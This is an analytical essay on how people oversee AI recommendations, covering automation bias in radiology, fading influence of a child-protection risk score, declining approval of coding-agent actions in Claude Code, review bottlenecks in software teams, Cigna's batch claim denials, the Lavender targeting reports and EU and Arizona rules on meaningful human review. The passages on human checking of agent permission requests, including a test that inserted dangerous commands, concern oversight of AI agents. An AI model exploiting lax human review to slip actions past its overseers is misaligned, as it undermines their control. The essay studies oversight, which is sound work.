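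In the visual puzzles, the AI's probabilities were more informative. Cohen and colleagues calculated how the students would have scored if they had accepted the AI's answer whenever its probability was much higher than the next one, and otherwise kept their own. The students would have scored 69.5%, compared with the 60.5% they achieved with the same probabilities on their screens. Cohen and colleagues devised this rule after the experiment, so it might do less well on new puzzles.

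## How do pace and judgement change over months and years of use?

Someone who uses the same system every day can learn how often it is right. She may also get used to it and stop looking for its mistakes. In both cases she will probably accept more recommendations and work faster, so it is hard for an observer to tell which has happened.

Both can happen to the same person, as the insurance reviewer shows. Each check costs $2 and each error she finds saves $100, so checking pays as long as she finds more than two errors per 100 claims. Suppose she starts by expecting to find five, and is as confident in that estimate as if she had based it on 100 checked claims. The software is wrong in 3% of cases and she catches half of its errors, so she finds 1.5 per 100. After about 600 claims, her estimate falls to two and she stops checking.

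That is a sensible decision, given what she has learned. But she learns about errors only by checking, so if an update later makes the software wrong in 10% of cases, she probably won't notice. At 30 claims a day, she would take 20 working days to reach this point, and most experiments would be over long before then.

### Five years with software that finds blood clots

The longest record of such changes comes from *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, by Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis. They collected 117,063 scans that 389 radiologists read for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. The scans date from 2012 to 2024 and come from eight sites of one hospital system, which introduced clot-detection software at different times between August 2019 and July 2022. When the software detects a clot, it moves the scan to the top of the queue and shows the radiologist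 an orange alert with a preview of the suspicious area.

At first, radiologists rejected about 30% of the clots that the software flagged. By year two they rejected 12% or 13%, and the rate then stayed roughly level. When the software found no clot, they throughout diagnosed one in 2% to 3% of cases.

The study also compares the periods before and after each site introduced the software:

| | Before | After |
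|---|---|---|
| Scans per radiologist per month, mean | 5.3 | 10.4 |
| Scans per radiologist per month, median | 3.2 | 5.4 |
| Hours from order to diagnosis, all patients | 3.57 | 3.72 |
| Hours from order to diagnosis, patients with a clot | 3.23 | 3.61 |
| Patients who died within 30 days | 4.3% | 5.1% |

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues sometimes call the hours "reading time", but they count from when a doctor orders the scan. The figure is therefore a turnaround time, which includes waiting for the scanner and waiting in the queue. A radiologist could halve or double the minutes spent on each scan without changing the figure much.

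Patients with a clot waited 23 minutes longer for a diagnosis after the software arrived, although it was supposed to get their scans read sooner. It may rarely have been able to do this, because the typical radiologist had already opened nearly all the flagged scans before the alert appeared. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that radiologists took longer to review flagged scans, but the extra 23 minutes could easily have come from another part of a process that lasts hours. They also cite Schmuelling and colleagues, who found that reporting and turnaround were no faster nine months after an emergency department introduced similar software.

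The near-doubling of scans per radiologist doesn't show that the software let radiologists do twice as much work. The figure covers only scans for suspected clots, and ten of these a month are a small part of a radiologist's job. Demand was also growing quickly. The hospital system performed about 900 such scans a month by 2020, and between 1,200 and 1,600 a month from late 2020 to 2022. The study's headline figure of a 16% rise in scans understates this growth because it compares a total from more than seven years with a total from about five years or less. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues acknowledge that staffing may also have changed.

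The study describes mortality as roughly unchanged. The one-year rate hardly changed, but the 30-day rate rose by 0.8 percentage points, far more than chance would normally produce with about 42,000 patients in each period. The software may not be the cause, because the pandemic began a few months after the first sites installed it and the share of scans from emergency departments rose from 56% to 75%. The study does not separate these influences, but planned later work would use the staggered rollout to estimate the software's own effect.

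### Did the radiologists learn, or stop checking?

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues offer two main explanations for the fall in rejections. Radiologists may have seen what happened to flagged patients and learned that the software was usually right, or they may have developed automation bias. Fear of liability for a missed clot could also have made them reject fewer flags.

Radiologists rejected about 18 fewer of every 100 flags by year two. They had learned something useful if nearly all of those 18 were real clots, but had begun to rely too much on the software if many were false alarms.

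Follow-up scans give a little information about whether the radiologists were right to reject the software's flags. Of 35,896 patients, 1,375 had another scan within 30 days. The percentages in the study imply that radiologists had rejected the software's flag on the first scan for only about 26 of them. On the second scan, the radiologist and the software agreed that 17 of these patients had no clot and that eight did. Most of the rejections therefore look reasonable, although the radiologists may have missed some of the eight clots the first time.

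This is weak evidence even about the rejections themselves. Radiologists rejected more than 900 flags, and patients rescanned within a month are unlikely to be typical. A new clot can also form between scans. Most importantly, the 26 patients come from all the years combined, so they can't show whether rejections became wiser or more careless over time.

The study also measured how often each radiologist moved the cursor over the preview image before signing the report. The table divides the radiologists into four groups of 38 or 39:

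| | Lowest | Second | Third | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags where they hovered over the preview | 8% | 18% | 26% | 45% |
| Flags they accepted | 81% | 88% | 91% | 81% |

The radiologists who hovered least were among those who accepted the fewest flags, which counts slightly against automation bias. If people accepted flags mainly because they didn't look at the evidence, this group should have accepted the most. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that these radiologists bypassed the alerts and relied on their own judgement, while those who hovered most inspected the alerts closely and found reasons to disagree. But a radiologist who ignores the preview may be studying the full scan instead. The data also come from comparing different radiologists, so they don't show whether anyone looked less carefully as the years passed.

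The rejection rate could have fallen without any radiologist changing her behaviour. On average, radiologists read these scans in only about 20 months, so many of those working in year two had probably not been there at the start. Only the three largest sites had the software for most of the first year, while the later averages include other sites. The developer also improved the interface during the study. An analysis that followed the same radiologists at the same sites would remove the effects of changes in radiologists and sites, but not those of the interface.

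The results for individual radiologists are even harder to interpret. The median rejection rate fell from about 20% to zero, while the rate for the most sceptical radiologists fell from about 65% to 30% and then rose to 50% by year five. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that some radiologists may have deferred too much at first and then become more independent. But some of the movement may be chance, because a radiologist with the median number of scans would see only about seven flags a year. A radiologist who rejects 13% of flags in the long run has a 38% chance of rejecting none in a given year, and a few rejections would put her among the sceptics.

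Radiologists' general experience did not predict how often they agreed with the software. Those who had left medical school more than 20 years earlier accepted 81% of its flags, compared with 83% for those who had left within the past five years. Neither this difference nor the overall trend was statistically significant. However, the study doesn't separate years in the profession from years using the software.

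### A risk score whose influence faded

People can also become less responsive to a system. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) studied child-protection teams in a large county in the western United States. The teams have about 15 minutes to decide whether to follow up each report of abuse or neglect. Starting in December 2021, the team leader could see a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the authorities would remove the child from home within two years. The score uses the family's history but not the new allegation.

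Because of a technical problem, the score could appear in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. Haim and Vaithianathan used this accident to estimate the score's effect. They conclude that it made teams less likely to follow up low-risk reports, and more likely to choose an informal assessment over a formal investigation when they did follow up. The effects were small. In the most detailed analysis, the follow-up rate for the lowest-risk reports was 3.7 percentage points lower when the score was available, a difference that could be due to chance.

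According to Haim and Vaithianathan, the effects were concentrated in the early months and then faded, even though team leaders consulted the score more often over time. The leaders may have looked at the score without letting it change their minds. Alternatively, the staff may have learned which kinds of family get low scores and no longer needed it. The score may also have become less accurate after the pandemic changed how people report abuse.

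Caseworkers signed up for meetings according to their own schedules, so the same person could see the score one morning and apply its lessons on another afternoon. If staff did learn this way, the morning and afternoon meetings would become more alike, and the effect estimated by comparing them would shrink even if the score was still shaping decisions. Haim and Vaithianathan doubt that staff used the score often enough to learn from it in this way. If they are right, learning is also a less convincing explanation for why the effect faded.

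The evidence that the effect faded at all is thin. The paper gives no month-by-month estimates. Its abstract describes a difference-in-differences design, but according to a later passage, the researchers couldn't use one because unreliable timestamps kept them from telling morning meetings from afternoon ones before the score was introduced. After the score was introduced, morning teams followed up 48% of reports and afternoon teams 37%, the opposite of what we would expect if the score reduced follow-ups. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on how the researchers adjusted for other differences between the meetings.

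If the fading is real, slow feedback may partly explain why these teams drifted away from their system while the radiologists moved towards theirs. A radiologist can look at the flagged vessel straight away and judge whether it contains a clot, but a caseworker may wait two years to learn whether a child was removed from home. By then she has little chance of connecting the outcome with a score she saw in a 15-minute discussion.

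### Programmers who stop approving every step

Some of the largest records of how people change with experience come from programming. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) presents Anthropic's data on the use of its product Claude Code, an AI agent that carries out tasks in many steps, such as editing files and running commands. New users let the agent run without approving any of its actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%.

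Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions. Perhaps people stop approving each step in advance and instead intervene when they see something going wrong. But users who approve every action can object when the agent asks, so they have less need to interrupt. The higher rate may therefore partly reflect the same objections made at a different moment. The rate also doesn't show how closely experienced users watched the other 91% of turns.

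Automatic approval could have doubled because wary users left, without any individual becoming more trusting. Suppose half of new users let the agent run freely in 40% of their sessions, while the other half are wary and never do. The average is 20%. If the wary users stop using the product, the average rises to 40%, although nobody's behaviour has changed. Anthropic notes that some of the actual increase may come from users changing the default settings to match their preference for a more independent agent.

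The agent was also improving. Its longest stretches of uninterrupted work grew steadily, and The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* lists product improvements, growing trust and more ambitious tasks as likely reasons. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. People who step in less when a system makes fewer mistakes may be relying on it sensibly.

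A later post, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many people approve by reflex, and used it to justify a new default in which software checks the actions instead. But Anthropic sells the product, and careful users who see mostly safe requests could equally have an approval rate this high. The same post reports that users reject 39% of the plans the agent shows them. They may save their attention for more important decisions, or they may have stronger opinions about plans.

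Anthropic also commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, which gives better evidence of how people check requests. During each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

The decline within one session is what one would expect if people check less after a long run of harmless requests. However, the testers worked in a test environment and had no project of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than usual. The post also doesn't say whether the dangerous command appeared at a random point. If it didn't, the testers who had already answered 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the beginning. The decline also doesn't show what happens over months, since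 people may be careful again at the start of each day.

### What happens to skill when the aid is gone?

A person who relies on a machine for long enough may become worse at working without it. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues published a study of doctors in Poland who had begun to use AI in colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. The AI marks possible adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. According to Sánchez, after the doctors started to use AI routinely, the share of examinations without AI in which they found an adenoma fell by about a fifth, from 28.4% to 22.4%.

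The study compared results before and after the change, so anything else that changed at the same time could also explain the drop. Patients examined without AI in the second period may have had fewer adenomas, for example, or the doctors may have been busier. Sánchez calls the result a "signal", his term for evidence from a single study or from a design that leaves room for other explanations. He concludes that it doesn't establish how large the effect of relying on AI is or how long it lasts. This is the only study of skill retention among the nine he appraised in detail.

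Even if AI caused the whole drop, the doctors may have changed their habits rather than lost skill. A doctor who is used to seeing a box around every growth may scan the screen less actively and could recover her old habits within a few days, while one who has forgotten what a flat adenoma looks like would need to learn it again. To tell these apart, researchers would have to keep measuring the doctors' performance after the AI is gone.

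A loss of unaided skill also has to be weighed against the benefit of the aid. Sánchez describes two randomised trials in which AI raised the detection rate during colonoscopy, from 40.4% to 54.8% in one and from 20.3% to 29.1% in the other. Suppose a doctor used to find adenomas in 28% of examinations, and routine use of AI lowers her unaided rate to 22%. If AI adds ten points, her rate with it is 32%. That is four points better than before with AI and six points worse without it, so her overall rate falls only if AI is missing from more than 40% of her examinations.

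This assumes that the AI still adds ten points after her own skill has declined. It might add less, because she has to find the adenomas it misses. The two trials don't show whether it does, because they compared examinations with and without AI and didn't measure how a doctor's own contribution changes with long use.

### Why a single session is too short

Some experiments show people changing within a single session. For example, the extra time Dell'Acqua's recruiters spent with the 75% AI shrank as they went on. But much slower changes also matter, because the time AI saved at Beijing Anzhen Hospital was still growing in the second year.

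A short experiment gives people little chance to learn how good a system is. If the software is wrong in 3% of cases, a participant who works through 40 cases has a 30% chance of seeing no errors. Researchers can add more errors, but then participants learn about a worse system than the one they would use at work.

Most trials ignore these changes altogether. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with the way people adapt. They propose measuring several effects separately. The following invented figures for a group of doctors show how these work:

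| Doctors' access to the AI | Correct decisions in month six |
|---|---|
| Never had it | 70% |
| First get it in month six | 78% |
| Have had it since month one | 75% |
| Had it for five months, then lost it | 66% |

The immediate effect is the gain from using the AI for the first time, here 78 − 70 = 8 points. The habituation effect is the difference that earlier use makes to scores with the AI, 75 − 78 = −3 points. Their sum is the global effect, 5 points, which a trial would measure if it compared only doctors who always had the AI with doctors who never did. The skilling effect compares doctors who have just lost the AI with doctors who never had it, 66 − 70 = −4 points. A one-session experiment can measure only the immediate effect.

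The signs of the two effects can together suggest what to do. If the immediate effect is negative and the habituation effect is positive, people need practice, which they could get before using the system on real cases. If the signs are reversed, as in the example, the benefit wears off. This could happen because the doctors accept too many wrong recommendations or ignore too many right ones. Wang and Baiocchi recommend interviews to find out which. Measuring overreliance and underreliance separately would also help.

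### Which studies can show how people adapt?

Researchers often decide at random, case by case, whether to show a person the AI's advice. This works well if each decision is independent of the last, but it can give misleading results if people develop habits. Wang and Baiocchi illustrate the problem by modelling three kinds of change: growing automation bias, alert fatigue (in which people start to ignore the advice) and gradual improvement in knowing when to rely on it.

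In their model of growing automation bias, the chance that a person agrees with the AI on a case where she sees its advice is:

chance of agreement = unaided agreement + immediate effect + habit effect × recent exposure

Recent exposure starts at 0 and changes after every case:

new exposure = ρ × old exposure + (1 − ρ) × last case

Here "last case" is 1 if she saw the AI's advice on that case and 0 if she didn't, and ρ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how slowly habits change. If ρ is 0.99, someone who always sees the advice needs about 230 cases to reach an exposure of 0.9.

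Suppose a radiologist would agree with the AI in 70% of cases without seeing its advice. Seeing the advice immediately adds 10 points, and habit gradually adds another 15 at full exposure. If she sees the advice on every case, her agreement starts at 80% and rises towards 95%. In a trial that shows her the advice on a random half of her cases, her exposure settles at around 0.5, and she agrees with about 87.5% of the advice she sees. However long the trial lasted, it would therefore understate how often she would eventually agree with the AI if the hospital used it on every scan, because she never gets the full exposure.

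The cases without advice can also mislead if using the AI has changed how she works without it, because they no longer show how she would have performed had she never used it. Comparing the child-protection teams' mornings with their afternoons has the same weakness, because the same staff could attend both.

Wang and Baiocchi propose assigning people, rather than cases, to different schedules. Some people always have the AI, some never have it, some start using it at different times, and the rest begin with it and lose it at different times. At each point, researchers can compare new users with long-standing ones, and people who have just lost the AI with people who never had it. Wang and Baiocchi call this a stepped double wedge design because a chart of the schedules has one wedge of starts and another of stops.

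The design needs many participants. A trial with five periods has ten schedules, and each needs at least one person. Dividing people among so many schedules makes every estimate less precise, so researchers who care only about the global effect would do better with two fixed groups. A hospital would also have to be willing to take a useful tool away from some of its doctors.

The rollout of the clot software happened to include half of this design, because its sites started at different times. For a while, researchers could compare experienced sites with new ones and with sites still waiting for the software. However, the hospital system didn't choose the start dates at random. The rollout also had no planned stops, so researchers can't use it to measure how the radiologists' unaided skill changed.

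Wang and Baiocchi also assume that the algorithm doesn't change during the trial and that one person's use of it doesn't affect another's decisions. Radiologists who share a reading room may well discuss the algorithm's mistakes, which would violate the second assumption unless researchers assigned whole departments to each schedule. With a coding agent, the assumption that the algorithm doesn't change fails whenever the maker releases an update. Researchers could keep an old version running for the trial, but by the time they had measured a year of adaptation, few people outside the trial might still be using it.

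## What happens when recommendations arrive faster than people can review them?

A reviewer who spends 20 minutes on each case can complete 24 cases in a 480-minute workday. If new software sends her 50 recommendations a day and she gets no help, she can keep up by cutting her time to 9.6 minutes per case or by approving 26 cases a day without reading them. If she keeps spending 20 minutes on every case, 26 cases a day will pile up, leaving a backlog of 520 cases after 20 working days, or almost 22 days of work.

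Suppose the software is wrong in 5% of cases and a 20-minute review catches 80% of its errors. When she received 24 cases a day, she missed 0.24 errors a day, or about one every four days. If she now receives 50, reads 24 and approves the rest unread, she misses 1.54 a day. The volume has roughly doubled and the missed errors have risen more than sixfold, although she works as hard and as carefully as before.

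Reading all 50 cases for 9.6 minutes each would catch more errors than reading only 24 in full, as long as the shorter review catches more than about 38% of errors. She could also catch more by choosing which 24 to read. If those cases contain 2 of the day's 2.5 errors and she catches 80% of the errors in the cases she reads, she misses only 0.9. She completes 50 cases a day with any of these approaches, so a manager who counts only completed cases can't tell which one she is using.

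### A company that doubled its output

Software companies keep unusually good records of this problem. A programmer submits a change as a "pull request", which a colleague normally reviews before anyone merges it into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double their merged pull requests within twelve months. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

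The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. That increase reflects AI and everything else that changed at the company. When He and colleagues compared developers with their coworkers in the same month, they estimated that AI had raised output about 1.46 times. They are more confident about the direction than the size, because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it.

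The company's pull requests rose 3.1 times, while the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The median pull request also grew, from 35 changed lines to 61. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a human fell from 39% to 21%.

These percentages look different as numbers of pull requests. For every 100 that developers submitted before the target, they later submitted 310:

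| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human review with a comment | 39 | about 65 |
| Human approval without a comment | 50 | about 146 |
| No human review | 11 | about 99 |

Reviewers commented on more pull requests than before, but most of the additional ones were approved without comment or had no human review. Software reviewed 84% of pull requests by the end, up from 19%, so at least half of the 99 had an automated review. Reviewers may still have read the code they approved without comment, since a careful reviewer has nothing to add to a sound change.

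The company also had a review queue for a while. Before the surge, 90% of pull requests that received a commented review were finished within about 63 hours of the first saved change. This peaked at 114 hours and was still 73 hours in 2026. Turnaround for all pull requests recovered much better because fewer of them went through the slow queue.

The evidence on quality is mostly reassuring but thin. Developers later reversed a slightly smaller share of changes, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The merge rate, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat, fell from 91% to 85%, so the share of changes that developers didn't merge rose from 9% to 15%. Someone has to notice a fault before reversing a change, and code that is hard to maintain may cause trouble only years later. If output doubles and the fault rate stays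 the same, the number of faults also doubles. He and colleagues conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but they can't rule out slower damage.

This was one company with unlimited AI budgets, and results from other projects are more mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. Humans reviewed about 80% of pull requests without signs of AI use, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with such signs. Weighting the results by contributor removed the gap, so a small number of very productive people may account for it. The review rate for contributors classed as "fleet operators" was below 30%, but it was already only about 50% in early 2024, before coding agents were in use.

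Organisations often respond to the extra volume by using more AI. Interviews in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) suggest that teams adopt AI reviewers because the number of pull requests is growing, rather than AI reviewers causing the growth. In the paper's survey, 79% of developers used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review, but only 13% used it to decide which pull requests deserved their attention. 89% checked whether the AI's comments on the pull requests they reviewed were valid, so the AI reviewer gave them more recommendations to assess.

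### Much more code, a few more releases

A company can keep merging code by reviewing less of it, but users benefit only when somebody turns the code into a product. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The table shows the estimated increases for autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types, and for interactive agents, which write and edit code alongside her:

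| | Autocomplete | Interactive agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 36% | 109% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% |
| Releases (published versions) | 10% | 20% |

Adding agents that work without supervision brought the total increase in commits to 180%, compared with 30% for releases. This comparison slightly exaggerates the gap because the unsupervised agents can make commits but can't publish releases. Without them, the increases are about 145% for commits and 30% for releases.

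Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage needs both the output of the previous stage and human effort, and a lot of one can't easily make up for a lack of the other. With their estimates, the standard form of such a model is:

output of next stage = (0.75 × X^(−3) + 0.25)^(−1/3)

Here X is the previous stage's output as a multiple of its usual level, and people at the next stage work as much as before. Autocomplete raises lines of code to 3.28 times the usual level, which the formula converts to 1.55 times as many files. After four more stages, it predicts 9% more releases. Even with unlimited code, it would predict only about 9.5% more. An organisation in this position gains almost nothing from writing code even faster until it improves the later stages.

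The two constants come from the autocomplete results, so the formula's close fit to those results is not an independent test. The formula underestimates the results for interactive agents, probably because they also help with later stages. The model also doesn't show that review is the obstacle, since people must also test the software, choose features and decide when to publish. A team with a monthly release schedule will make twelve releases a year however much code each one contains.

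App store data provide a check that doesn't depend on how teams count releases. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in most of the four marketplaces they studied, but no increase in total use of new apps in the three months after release. The extra apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet, which would mean that users' attention has also not grown with the supply.

### When people add to their own queue

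The reviewer in the example does not choose to receive 50 cases. People with AI tools can also create extra work for themselves, according to an eight-month study of a US technology company with 200 employees by Xingqi Maggie Ye and Aruna Ranganathan. Ye, who regularly observed staff on site and conducted more than 40 interviews, described the study to Laura Counts of UC Berkeley's Haas School of Business.

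Employees took on tasks that someone else would previously have done or that nobody would have attempted. They sent prompts at lunch, before meetings and in the evening. They also worked on several jobs at once, for example by running AI processes in the background while they reviewed code. Many enjoyed the momentum at the time, but when they looked back on their work as a whole, some said they felt busier and less able to switch off.

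Ye warns that constant switching and less rest can impair judgement and lead to more errors. The study doesn't measure judgement or errors, and without a comparison group it can't show how much of the extra work AI caused. But its observations cast doubt on the idea that people will use the time they save on easy cases to check hard ones. These employees seem to have spent much of their saved time starting new work, which someone then had to review.

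### How an algorithm slowed an agency

Automation can also reduce the number of cases an organisation completes. Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026), in *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, ran an experiment at Peru's environmental enforcement agency, which had a large backlog in 2023 and had hired dozens of temporary analysts. An algorithm assigned cases to analysts, a job team managers had previously done, but gave no advice on how to decide them.

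The experiment covered 95 analysts and 1,405 cases. An algorithm drew up case lists for a randomly chosen group of analysts, based on each case's complexity, legal deadline and expected processing time, and gave them fairly equal workloads. Managers assigned cases to the rest. By the end of the year, analysts had completed 44.1% of the cases that managers assigned and 37.8% of those that the algorithm assigned.

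After adjusting for differences between cases and analysts, Ferreira and Cermeño León estimate that the algorithm lowered on-time completion by 5 percentage points. The result is significant only at the 10% level, and a separate test that randomly reshuffled the groups gave p = 0.07. Completed cases took about as long to process in both groups, so the loss appears in throughput.

This is probably because managers knew their staff. Experienced analysts were about 15 points more likely than others to receive a complex case when managers assigned the work, but only 3 points more likely when the algorithm did. Completion also fell mainly in complex cases, though this result is again on the edge of statistical significance.

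How a manager matches cases to analysts can greatly affect how many get reviewed, as an invented example shows. An experienced analyst needs 40 minutes for a hard case and 20 for an easy one, while a new analyst needs 100 and 25. If the experienced analyst takes all the hard cases and the new one takes all the easy ones, they complete 12 hard and 19 easy cases in a day. If both receive an equal mix, which is fairer, they complete about 12 of each, or about seven fewer cases in total.

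The experiment may overstate how well managers perform, because they had fewer analysts to think about than usual. It also tested an algorithm that managers couldn't overrule, so it provides little evidence about one that suggests a list and lets them change it. The same software worked better when the agency used it more gently, to display a suggested completion date next to a case. Analysts were then about 4 percentage points more likely to finish that case on time, although they may have done so partly by putting off cases without dates.

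### Cigna's claim denials

In software, companies can often choose to skip a review, but insurers in many US states must by law have a doctor review a claim before they reject it on medical grounds. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

According to reports based on internal documents and interviews with former Cigna employees, a system called PxDx compares each claim's diagnosis with a list of the tests and procedures that Cigna accepts for it. Claims that don't match go to a doctor, who can sign the denials in batches without opening a patient's file. One former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 denials took ten seconds.

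The volume alone rules out long reviews. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in those two months. With about 40 eight-hour working days, she could have spent at most 9.5 seconds on each claim on average, even if she had done nothing else. At five minutes per claim, the same work would have needed more than 30 doctors.

Normal review would also have removed the financial reason for denying the claims. In 2014, Cigna estimated that adding a nerve test to the list would lead to 17,800 more denials a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. Former executives said that processing a denial with normal review could cost a few hundred dollars. At $200 each, the reviews would have cost about $3.6 million, so paying for the tests would have cost Cigna less.

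Patients can appeal, but Cigna expected only 5% to do so. If wrongly denied patients appeal no more often than others, 95% of the mistakes remain. One patient who did appeal, a doctor, had to go to an outside reviewer before Cigna paid for a $350 vitamin D test. According to a congressional inquiry that ProPublica later reported on, patients in Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans appealed about a fifth of certain denials and won about 80% of those appeals. Those appeals involved a different kind of request, and people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the 80% is not an error rate for PxDx.

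Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said the system exists to speed up payment for routine screenings, denied that doctors reject claims without examining them, and said nobody goes without care because the reviews take place after treatment. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built the system, defended it as a cheap way to identify claims that Cigna had a right to deny, but he said that no doctor or nurse reviews those claims.

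In a lawsuit that began in July 2023 and is still unresolved, the plaintiffs accuse Cigna's doctors of denying thousands of claims "en masse without meaningful medical review", according to the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025). InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* reports that the judge dismissed some claims because they were filed too late, and ruled that three plaintiffs had no standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment. Two named plaintiffs remained after another left the case on 12 August 2026, according to a *Joint Stipulation* (2026). A second *Joint Stipulation*, filed later that month, shows that both sides were still exchanging evidence and that Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages. They are coordinating witness interviews with another class action over PxDx in Connecticut.

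### Israeli target approvals

In April 2024, +972 Magazine and Local Call published Yuval Abraham's *Lavender*, an investigation based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said that at one stage of the war in Gaza, a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was a man.

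The officers also said that the army had checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand, found the system about 90% accurate, and then allowed them to rely on the list. A sample like this can show how often the system is wrong, but not which of the other names are mistakes. Confirming that a target is male would catch an error only if the system had marked a woman. Spending longer on that check would not help an officer tell a militant from a male civilian.

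The Israeli army denied the central claim, saying that it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict who is one. It described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently and confirm that it is lawful. The public evidence still consists mainly of the officers' anonymous accounts and this denial. Records of what analysts opened before each approval would help settle the dispute, but the army has not published them.

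### How the law tells a decision from a signature

European data protection law gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a significant decision based "solely" on automated processing. A company could try to avoid this rule by having an employee approve whatever the computer produces. The EU's data protection authorities therefore say in their guidelines that human involvement must be more than token, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

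In its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, had supplied a score to a bank that then refused someone a loan. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the bank made the decision. Without the ruling, the applicant could be left without an explanation, because the bank couldn't explain the score and the company that could would not count as having made a decision.

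This test depends on how much the score influences the result, not on the bank's procedure. A loan officer may spend 20 minutes on every application and still refuse everybody with a low score. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to refusal. That finding is evidence of the score's influence, but like any acceptance rate, it doesn't show how carefully the bank checked.

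Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also remain aware of automation bias, which the article names explicitly. When a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other bodily features, two competent people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

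The article sets no limit on how many cases one overseer may handle. A separate article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to give overseers the necessary training, authority and support, and a regulator could argue that support includes enough time. But even a well-trained reviewer with full authority has only 9.6 minutes per case when handling 50 cases in an eight-hour day.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law has moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring and recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. The Act doesn't cover military systems.

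Arizona's HB 2175, signed in 2025 and in effect since July 2026, is closer to the Cigna dispute. Before a health insurer denies a claim or a request for treatment as medically unnecessary, a medical director must review it individually, using independent medical judgement and not relying solely on a recommendation from another source. This would clearly prohibit signing 50 such denials with one click, but it's less clear how a regulator would prove that a doctor who signed them one at a time had used no judgement.

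### Is time per case a fair test?

Review time is appealing evidence because computers record it and a judge can understand it. A very short review time can show that a person did not read what the decision depended on. For example, someone who spent 1.2 seconds on a claim file that takes at least a minute to open and read cannot have read it.

An average review time is weaker evidence about a single claim than about the whole system. A doctor who spends a minute on each of two claims and signs another 98 unread averages about 1.2 seconds per claim. Somebody who challenges one denial therefore needs the record for that claim. The average is enough for a challenge to the whole system, because it shows that the doctor can't have read most of the files.

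Short review times don't always mean poor review. The German radiologists took a median of 16 seconds to read mammograms that the AI had tagged as normal, less than the 20 seconds the Israeli officer described, yet the programme found more cancers with AI than without it. The radiologists had the relevant evidence in front of them, and 20 seconds is enough time to look at an image. But evidence that a man belongs to an armed group might include phone records, contacts and informants' reports, and an officer can hardly weigh all of that in the same time.

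A fairer test compares the review time with the minimum a competent person would need to examine the relevant evidence. This minimum will differ between a mammogram, a loan application and a ten-line change to a program. Records of which documents the reviewer opened would often be more useful than the review time, because they show whether she could have had any information that the system lacked.

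A long review time is poor evidence of care, because the reviewer may have left the file open while she made coffee. If a regulator required at least two minutes per claim, an insurer could make the "deny" button appear only after two minutes. The rule wouldn't make anyone read the file, though it would raise the insurer's costs and so might lead it to deny fewer small claims.

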